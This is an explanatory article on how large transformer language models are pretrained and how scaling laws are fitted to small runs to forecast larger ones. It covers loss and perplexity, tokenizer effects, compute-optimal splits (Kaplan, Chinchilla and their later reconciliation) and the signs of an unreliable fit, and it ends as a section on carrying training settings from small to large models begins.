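# Training Large Transformers and Inferring the Limits of Scaling

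## What a training run measures and what people ask of it

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Almost all the leading ones are transformers, a type of neural network in which each position in a text can draw on information from the positions before it. Companies train them on thousands of chips for weeks or months. A training run of that size is too expensive to repeat until it comes out well, so developers first train small models and extrapolate from them using fitted formulas called scaling laws. People also cite these formulas in public arguments about whether AI progress is about to stall or accelerate out of control, and both sides often draw conclusions that the formulas don't support.

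### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the first and longest-studied stage of training. A tokenizer cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's parameters are numbers that start out random. At each position in the text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the training software checks the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered that probability, and the software adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the true token more likely. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

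Trained models pick up grammar and facts that no programmer entered. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example that apples grow on trees. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that prediction is the same task as compression, because the more probability a model gives to what comes next, the fewer bits it takes to store the text with the model's help. This is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor on a very large corpus.

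### Loss and perplexity by hand

Loss is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the correct next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. In an example with invented numbers, a model processes the sentence "The kettle began to boil". After "The", it gives "kettle" a probability of 0.01, then "began" 0.1, "to" 0.9 and "boil" 0.5. The negative natural logs are 4.61, 2.30, 0.11 and 0.69. Their sum is 7.71, which divided by four tokens gives a loss of 1.93 nats (the unit used with natural logs). Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 6.9, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Some publications plot the loss under the name "log-perplexity".

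More than half of the total loss comes from "kettle", and no amount of training would remove all of it, because a sentence that opens with "The" can continue in almost any way. The irreducible loss in a scaling law is meant to capture the part of the loss that comes from real unpredictability in the text. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper from which much of the later work descends, used that vocabulary.

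Most comparisons between losses are unsound. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer as well as the model. Suppose a different tokenizer splits "kettle" into "ket" and "tle", and a second model gives the pieces probabilities of 0.0125 and 0.8. Their product is still 0.01, so both models assign the sentence the same probability. But the same 7.71 nats are spread over five tokens, so the loss drops to 1.54 and the perplexity to 4.7. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the text is in a script the model has never seen. The tokenizer breaks the text into pieces as small as single bytes, and perplexity falls even though the model has not learned the language.

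The usual fix is to divide the total loss by a property of the text, such as its length in bytes, instead of by the number of tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts loss per token to bits per byte by multiplying it by the number of tokens, then dividing by the number of bytes and by the natural log of 2. For the kettle sentence, both tokenizers give 0.53 bits per byte, counting the 21 bytes after "The".

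Bits per byte puts models with different tokenizers on the same scale, but it still favors some tokenizers over others. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) calculated bits per byte for untrained models that spread probability evenly, and found that a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best on English web text. They also examined a set of models that shared one 24-layer design and the same training documents but used 85 different tokenizers. Bits per byte was only weakly correlated with test scores (−0.30 on school mathematics problems and +0.02 on a grammar test). A small gap between models with different tokenizers is therefore poor evidence about which is better. The models were all of similar quality and the scores were noisy, so these results hardly show that loss is useless for telling a weak model from a strong one.

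Changing the dataset makes scores even harder to compare. Greene ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models over several texts. The 14-billion-parameter model needed 0.60 bits per byte for 2026 news articles and 1.87 for *Finnegans Wake*, while a model with 0.6 billion parameters needed only 0.80 for the news. Anyone who saw only the small model's score on news and the large model's score on Joyce would rank the models backwards. How difficult a text is for people doesn't help predict how well models will score on it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, points out that hard mathematics is often more predictable to good models than a stranger's blog, because the mathematics follows conventions while the blogger changes subject and mentions friends by name. A single average over mixed text hides these differences, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark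 that reports fit to 546 separate domains.

Loss is still comparable between models tested on the same text with the same tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues found that when they tested their models on books or Wikipedia instead of the kind of web pages used in training, the loss shifted by a roughly constant amount and otherwise improved in step with the loss on the training distribution. The trend in loss therefore often carries over to other datasets, even though its level depends on the dataset.

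### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the size of a pretraining run: the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the training compute (C), which is the count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues derived the approximation that ties them together. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about 2N operations. Working backwards to find the adjustments costs about twice as much again, another 4N. So each token costs 6N, and the whole run costs

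C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens, about the scale of the runs in the tokenizer comparison above, takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in under 17 hours. If both the model and the dataset were a hundred times larger, the same machine would need 19 years. The rule leaves out some of the work of attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, and this omission matters more for longer stretches of text. It also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token.

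Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers or actions. Roughly, according to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the same Jared Kaplan as the 2020 paper, now chief science officer of Anthropic, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't reflect post-training. Two products built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss, even if they perform differently.

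### Power laws and the choice of axes

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by some fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whether the model was small or large, provided that data and compute were not holding it back. For compute the relation has the form L = a × C^(−α), with α about 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − α log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. That is why charts of scaling laws have logarithmic axes, on which each step along the scale is a multiplication, and why the points fall along a line. (Later formulas add the irreducible loss as a constant, so the line eventually bends towards a floor.)

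The same training results look very different on different axes. Suppose five runs follow L = 4 × C^(−0.05) exactly, where L is the loss and C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's.

| Compute | Loss | Fall in loss per extra unit of compute | log₁₀ of compute | log₁₀ of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | – | 0 | 0.602 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 0.048 | 1 | 0.552 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 0.0043 | 2 | 0.502 |
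| 1,000 | 2.83 | 0.00038 | 3 | 0.452 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 0.000034 | 4 | 0.402 |

The same runs can be plotted correctly on linear or logarithmic axes, but the two charts give different impressions of progress. On linear axes, the first three runs fall within the leftmost hundredth of the chart. The curve drops steeply and then becomes almost flat, which a reader would call a plateau. On logarithmic axes, each run lowers the log of the loss by another 0.050, and the same reader would see steady progress with no sign of stopping.

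With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* finds the same factor in a published chart, where lowering the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. It argues that the chart hides these extreme diminishing returns because its axes stretch any power law from corner to corner. A companion piece, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, gives the rule of thumb that a logarithmic vertical axis makes exponential growth look steady, as in charts of Moore's law, while a logarithmic horizontal axis makes a trend look better than it is by hiding how fast the inputs are growing. The criticism is fair for loss, but people buy a model for what it can do. Whether lowering the loss from 3.18 to 2.83 is worth ten times the money depends on what the model can do afterwards, which the chart doesn't show.

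### Three meanings of "smooth"

People who call AI progress smooth may mean that loss falls smoothly with scale, that abilities grow smoothly with scale, or that progress from one year to the next is steady (or steadily accelerating). These are separate claims, but people routinely use evidence for one to support another.

The claim about loss has the best support. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. But *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues that clear laws exist only between model size, the amount of data from a fixed distribution, and loss on held-out text from that same distribution. "Scaling" in the looser sense of adding more of everything has also worked, but no such law describes it.

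Abilities can jump while the loss glides. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, used the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version managed 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. They compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. The arithmetic of averages bears them out. If one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving those answers a probability of 0.01 to giving them 0.99, the overall loss falls by less than 0.000005 nats. No chart would show it. (CSET recounts the dispute over whether such jumps persist under scoring that gives partial credit.)

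The loss can also change a great deal while a test score stays flat or rises gently, because the score depends on only part of what goes into the loss. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option gets the most probability. Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models had losses ranging from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte on the answers to MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but all had the same accuracy of 22.95%.

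A scaling law doesn't include time, so predicting when a model will reach a given loss also requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow. Under the same law, with the exponent of 0.05, a company that multiplies its compute by ten every year cuts its loss by 11% a year, while one that doubles its compute every year cuts its loss by about 3% a year. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) interprets the compute in a scaling law as an abstract quantity of work, so the practical burden of reaching a given loss also depends on how efficiently developers can do that work.

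Models can keep improving while their pretraining loss barely changes. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes, from the losses OpenAI has published for its own base models, that little changed in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. It credits nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period to post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that an acceleration in benchmark results roughly coincided with reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. That acceleration therefore points to changes after pretraining, not to a steeper scaling law.

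### Who sees which evidence

The pretraining teams at the large companies have the most information about training runs. They know the parameters, tokens, compute and data mixture of every run, including the failures, and they can measure any model on private text with a single tokenizer. Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that labs rarely share such data. They withhold it for commercial reasons. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

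Academics can inspect small models fully and control how they are trained, but they see very little of large ones. The 85-tokenizer comparison held the documents and their order constant, which nobody can do when comparing rival commercial products. But its models had between 1.0 and 1.6 billion parameters, and a university can seldom check whether a result at that size holds after a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Ganguli and colleagues were already documenting a widening gap between academia and industry in 2022.

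Outside forecasters mostly work from release dates and public benchmark scores. When they do get losses, they may not know the training compute behind them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, uses 13 loss values from OpenAI set against dates. Raschka wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without compute figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a lower loss came from a bigger run, a better method or more code in the training data.

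Models with downloadable weights narrow the gap, because anyone with enough hardware can measure their loss directly. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models and relates it to release dates and to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. At equal loss, later models gained 6.9 points a year on the index, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models were improving overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the proportion holds for closed frontier models, which only those who hold the data could check.

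## Fitting a scaling law to small training runs

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between model size and length of training. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so doubling the parameters, N, means halving the tokens, D. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares the choice to using a telescope, with model size as the aperture and length of training as the exposure time. A wide aperture with a short exposure can give a good image, and so can a narrow aperture with a long one. The compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, lies somewhere between the extremes. Developers search for it with the same small runs they use to forecast the loss. The two best-known searches, in 2020 and 2022, produced very different results, and researchers didn't work out why until 2024.

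### From a grid of runs to a formula

The developer first chooses a set of model sizes and several token counts for each size. They train a model for each combination, using the same tokenizer, data mixture and general design, and record its final loss. They then pick a formula with a few unknown constants and use software to adjust the constants until the formula's losses are as close as possible to the measured ones. Finally, they put the N and D of the planned large run into the formula to predict its loss.

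Mistakes in the training runs, such as a mismatched learning rate schedule, can distort the fit. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, normally rises from near zero during a warmup and later decays. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that the final loss is noticeably worse if the decay schedule is more than 25% longer than the run. So the loss halfway through a long run is higher than a run of half the length would reach with its own schedule. A careful grid therefore has a separate run for every token count, which takes a lot of compute.

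### Kaplan's law and the turn to large models

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Their parameter count, N, excludes the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the lists of numbers that the rest of the network processes. They fitted a separate power law for each resource and found exponents of 0.05 for compute, 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data.

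"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" looked for the model size that reached the lowest loss at each level of compute, C. The optimal model size, N, grew as C^0.73, while the optimal number of training tokens, D, grew only as C^0.27. With a thousand times the compute, this rule called for a model about 155 times larger, trained on only 6.5 times as many tokens. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data" because larger models learned more from each token. The most compute-efficient way to reach a given loss was to train a very large model and stop well before it had finished improving.

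Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, also on 300 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

### Chinchilla's three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training tokens.

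One method was to train each model size for four different durations, plot all the loss curves against compute C, and find the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels. The parameter counts and training tokens of these models both grew as C^0.50.

Another method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" was to fix the compute and vary the model size. At each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the researchers trained models of different sizes, with the budget determining the number of tokens. Plotting loss against model size gives a valley, because the smallest models have too little capacity and the largest see too few tokens. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law to those points. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best token count as compute to the power 0.51.

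For the last method they fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss. The second and third terms are the penalties for having a finite number of parameters and training on a finite number of tokens, respectively. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. This method gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

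All three methods contradicted Kaplan's law. They implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so with a thousand times the compute, the model should be roughly 32 times larger and trained on roughly 32 times as many tokens. The first two methods put the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter, while Gopher had about one. Repeating the valley method on other data gave similar exponents for parameters, 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on code.

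### Deriving the compute-optimal split

The formula turns the choice of split into a short piece of calculus. With compute fixed, D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the second term shrinks and the third grows. The lowest loss is where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which simplifies to

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In words, the split is right when 1% more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% more tokens. If extra tokens would help more, the model is too big for its budget. Solving for N and D gives

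N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both powers are one half and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every scale. If α is larger than β, the best ratio rises with compute. A small error in either exponent therefore causes an error in the recommended ratio, which grows the further the developer extrapolates.

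### A worked forecast

Hoffmann and colleagues' final model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the published constants, the size term is 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 406.4/4,868 ≈ 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 410.7/2,517 ≈ 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.94 nats. If the developer keeps 20 tokens per parameter at larger budgets, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies both N and D by the square root of 10, about 3.16.

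| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Increasing compute a hundredfold lowers the loss by only 6% and the perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1, but it halves the part of the loss above E, from 0.247 to 0.124. Which description is fairer depends on whether E is really a floor and whether the fit has estimated it correctly.

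### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods implied that the best model for Gopher's compute budget had between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla, at the top of that range, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. That compute budget was almost 200 times the largest in their valley experiments. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher's size and token count, and 1.94 for Chinchilla's.

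Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher. On MMLU, an exam-style test, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. On 62 varied tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text better in every part of the Pile, a large text collection, though Hoffmann and colleagues warned that a model with four times the training data is more likely to have seen some of the test text. Because Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, it also takes less compute to run.

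This is strong evidence that the large models of the time had too many parameters for their training data, but much weaker evidence that the best ratio is exactly 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, and nobody trained a 35-billion or 140-billion model on the same budget to find the size with the lowest loss. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer than Gopher. A smaller test avoids the optimizer difference. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with 4.74 billion parameters, about what Kaplan's law implies, and one with 2.80 billion, about what their own first method implies. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

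*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget and does not include the cost of running the model afterwards. This limitation applies even if 20 is the correct ratio. Developers who expect heavy use deliberately train smaller models on far more tokens.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so they measured the losses for short runs when the learning rate had barely begun to decay. The survey just mentioned still gives a similar explanation, that the losses were measured too early in training.

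Experiments in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) suggest a different explanation. The team reproduced Kaplan's law and then corrected its possible faults one at a time, analyzing over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. A second dataset gave nearly the same sequence of results. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row goes back to a learning rate with no decay.

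| Setup | Exponent for optimal N | Optimal tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

(Kaplan's own uncorrected exponent was 0.88. The 0.73 in the law came after an adjustment for batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between updates.)

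The last layer of a transformer converts its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the compute this layer uses. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the layer accounts for most of a small model's compute. In Porian and colleagues' models, leaving the layer out understated total compute by about 10% for the largest and about 90% for the smallest.

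The warmup distorted the fit in a different way. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, which was longer than the optimal training run for the smallest models. Small models needed extra tokens to get through it, so they appeared to need a lot of data. The apparent need for data then grew slowly with scale, so the fit assigned most of any extra compute to parameters. The batch size of half a million tokens also suited only the large models, because it gave a small model only a few hundred updates in its whole run.

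Matching the decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues gave as the explanation, moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the last row agrees with Chinchilla without any decay. Decay lowers the loss, so a developer still wants it in the final run, but it has little effect on the estimated split.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They rewrote Chinchilla's formula in terms of non-embedding parameters. This makes a negligible difference for large models, but in a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters, embeddings are half of the total. They then simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a power law to the results. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of Chinchilla's constants they used, which is close to Kaplan's 0.73. On log-log axes, the true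 relationship in that range is a curve, but a straight line fits it well enough to be mistaken for it.

As a check, Pearce and Song trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, while leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Changing the learning-rate schedule only moved the exponent between 0.46 and 0.49. They attribute most of the disagreement to parameter counting, but it accounts for a bit over a third in Porian and colleagues' sequence of corrections. The exact shares probably depend on the setup. Both groups found that counting was the largest single cause and that the schedule was a minor one.

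Pearce and Song also explain why the two papers' compute exponents look so different. Kaplan's 0.057, for runs at a fixed batch size, describes the whole loss, while Chinchilla's formula gives 0.155 to 0.178 for the part above the constant E. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's form, which has no such constant, to small models simulated from Chinchilla's formula, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. Exponents from two papers may therefore seem to disagree because only one of their formulas includes a constant.

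Every error in this episode affected the smallest runs most. Porian and colleagues found that shorter warmup and better optimizer settings lowered the loss a lot at small scale and hardly at all at large scale. If the measured losses of the smallest runs are too high, the fitted line is too steep, and extrapolating to larger runs increases the error.

### The refit of Chinchilla's formula

Chinchilla's formula had a flaw that nobody reported for two years. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt by Epoch AI (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), recovered the results of 240 runs from one of the published charts by reading each point's position and colour, then fitted the same formula again. The standard errors from the new fit are in brackets.

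| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Exponent for optimal N | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

Readers should have doubted the confidence intervals in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent for optimal N. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

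One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller value made the fitting software stop before it found the best constants. The team estimated uncertainty by refitting the formula on random samples of the runs. Those fits also stopped early, close to where they had started, so they all gave nearly the same answer and the resulting interval was too narrow.

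Rounding introduced further error. The paper prints β as 0.28, although the precise value was 0.2849. The formula raises the number of tokens to this power, so at 100 billion tokens even that small difference inflates the data term by about 13%.

The original constants are also inconsistent with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla. At the best split of compute, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, the unrounded original constants give 0.029 for the left side and 0.041 for the right, so a smaller model trained on more tokens would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. With the refitted constants, both sides are about 0.028. The best split at Chinchilla's budget is 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens under the original constants, and 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens under the refit, which is almost exactly what the team built. The refit therefore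 brings this method into line with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which came from the other two methods.

Following the wrong constants would have made surprisingly little difference at this scale. According to the original formula, switching from Chinchilla's split to the supposedly better one would have lowered the loss by just 0.003 nats, about as much as using 10% more compute. Loss changes little near the optimal split, so mistakes do little harm, but the optimum is also hard to find. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is still compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

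Errors in the fitted constants affect forecasts of the loss more than they affect the split. Under the refit, the three predictions in the worked example become 1.97, 1.92 and 1.89. At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the predictions from the two sets of constants differ by 0.07 nats, which is as much as the original formula predicts the loss will fall with the first tenfold increase in compute.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper don't match the model designs it lists. A standard formula gives counts that differ by 3.6% to 15.2%, depending on the model, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays near 20 whichever counts are used in the fit. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, the ratio changed but stayed constant across compute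 budgets. When they instead added or subtracted a fixed number of parameters, up to 40 million, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and the best ratio began to change with scale. Leaving out embeddings is roughly this second type of error, since embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters in small models.

### Grids that cover too few ratios

After Chinchilla, many researchers trained all their small models at one or a few fixed ratios, often 20 tokens per parameter. Such runs are poor data for fitting the formula, though the ratio may be a good one for training a model. If D is always 20 × N, the size term and the data term shrink together, so researchers can't determine from the fit how much each contributes.

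For example, suppose two fits both have α and β equal to 0.35, but one has A = 400 and B = 1,000 while the other has A = 600 and B = 429. At 20 tokens per parameter, they predict the same loss for every model size, and for a model with a billion parameters that loss is 0.53 nats above E. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first fit predicts a loss 0.39 nats above E for the same model, and the second predicts 0.47. No number of extra runs at 20 tokens per parameter would show which fit is right.

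Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that this problem affects four common formulas and gets worse as the two exponents approach each other, and in real fits the exponents are usually close. The team also trained about 1,900 small models to measure the effect. One grid used 12 tokens-per-parameter ratios, all between 1 and 5. The other crossed ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied freely. The fit to the crossed grid predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

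The choice of grid also changed the advice on how to use extra compute. For models of the same design trained on Wikipedia, the fit to the narrow grid implied that the optimal N grows as C^0.36, while the fit to the crossed grid implied C^0.68. A developer following the first fit would use most of any extra compute to train on more data, while one following the second would use most of it to add parameters.

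The mathematical argument holds at any scale, but all of these models had fewer than 77 million parameters, so the size of the practical benefit at a billion parameters and above is still uncertain. Kricheli and colleagues also examined ten public collections of larger and smaller runs, where subsets with free ratios beat equally large subsets with fixed ratios only about half the time. The free-ratio subsets won 53% to 76% of comparisons when they passed a test of coverage and the fixed-ratio subsets failed it.

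A developer can apply the coverage test before training anything, since it needs only the planned ratios and a rough value for β. Of 24 published grids, 13 failed. Hoffmann and colleagues' grid passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. For a developer planning 20 runs, Kricheli and colleagues suggest ten at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 400, with model sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A single ratio is still adequate for forecasting a larger run at that same ratio. In that case, they recommend merging the two terms into one, since the data can't separate them.

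### More flexible formulas

Hoffmann's formula assumes that the penalties for limited model size and limited data add up, and that each follows a single power law at every scale, though neither has to be true. It also assumes that no training text is repeated. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 extension by Muennighoff and colleagues in which each further pass through the same data counts for less. When the model sees every token only once, the extension reduces to Hoffmann's formula.

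Caballero and colleagues' own formula joins several power laws end to end with smooth bends between them, and the fit determines where the bends are and how sharp. Other terms allow the loss to rise as an input grows, which happens when a model memorizes repeated text or when the learning rate is too high. The inputs can include parameters, data, training steps, optimizer settings and the number of steps a model takes when answering. Caballero and colleagues report that their formula extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier ones across the architectures and tasks they tried.

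The formula's many constants may make it hard to fit. A single component with two inputs and one bend has seven, while Hoffmann's whole formula has five, and those were hard to estimate even with hundreds of runs. A flexible formula can describe a bend that the small runs have reached, but it can't do much to predict a sharp bend that begins beyond the largest of them. Flexibility also doesn't make up for a narrow grid. A 2025 law called Farseer mainly adds a term for the interaction between N and D, and Kricheli and colleagues show that this term is just as hard to estimate from runs at one ratio of N to D.

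### Signs of an untrustworthy fit

A close match to the runs used for fitting is weak evidence that a formula will predict new ones. In Kricheli and colleagues' experiments, the formula fitted to the narrow grid matched its own runs better than the one fitted to the crossed grid (an R² of 0.985 against 0.953, where 1 is perfect) but predicted new runs less well (0.837 against 0.932). A more useful test is to set the largest runs aside, fit the formula to the rest and check how well it predicts the ones set aside. Hoffmann and colleagues used held-out larger runs to choose how heavily to penalize outliers. The settings that gave large errors more weight followed the smaller runs too closely and predicted the larger ones badly.

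It also helps to refit on different parts of the grid. Hoffmann and colleagues split their best runs into thirds by compute, fitted each third separately and got three different slopes. The trend curved in a direction that favours even smaller models at large compute budgets, but they left this curvature out of their formula.

A few runs can strongly affect a fitted constant without affecting the choice of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues had excluded five runs with very few tokens per parameter. Putting them back raised B from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, but the best ratio was still only 25.6 tokens per parameter. That fit is good enough for choosing a model size, though not for measuring B. The relevant standard error is that of the quantity the developer plans to use.

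Independent methods of fitting a scaling law should agree, and a gap between them deserves more attention than it usually gets. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model should be trained on 21 trillion tokens by their first method and 94 trillion by their third. Both estimates appeared in their 2022 paper, two years before Besiroglu and colleagues explained the fitting error that largely caused the gap.

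A constant at the edge of its allowed range is another sign of an unreliable fit. The crossed-grid fit that gave C^0.68 on Wikipedia had an E of exactly zero, the lowest value the software allowed. An E of zero would mean that a large enough model could predict every next word with certainty. So although the crossed grid predicted held-out runs better, the model sizes it implies are not very trustworthy either.

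Laws fitted to the same runs can also contradict each other at a larger scale, as Kaplan and colleagues noticed in their own results. Their compute law predicted that the loss would fall steadily while the amount of data grew slowly, but their data law predicted a higher loss for so little data. The two laws conflicted from around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their laws must break down by that point. Chinchilla's training run used about two thirds of that compute.

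## Checking a large run against its forecast

A team that trusts its fit spends most of its compute on one run far larger than any it has tried. The formula's prediction of that run's loss holds only if the run is as well tuned and as free of faults as the small ones. Searching for good settings at full size would take too much compute, so the team has to work them out from small models.

### Carrying settings up from small models

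The learning rate is the most troublesome setting. In the usual transformer setup, the best learning rate falls as the model gets wider, so a rate that suits a small model is too high for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to rescale the settings so that their best values stay the same at every width, using a scheme called maximal update parametrization, or µP.

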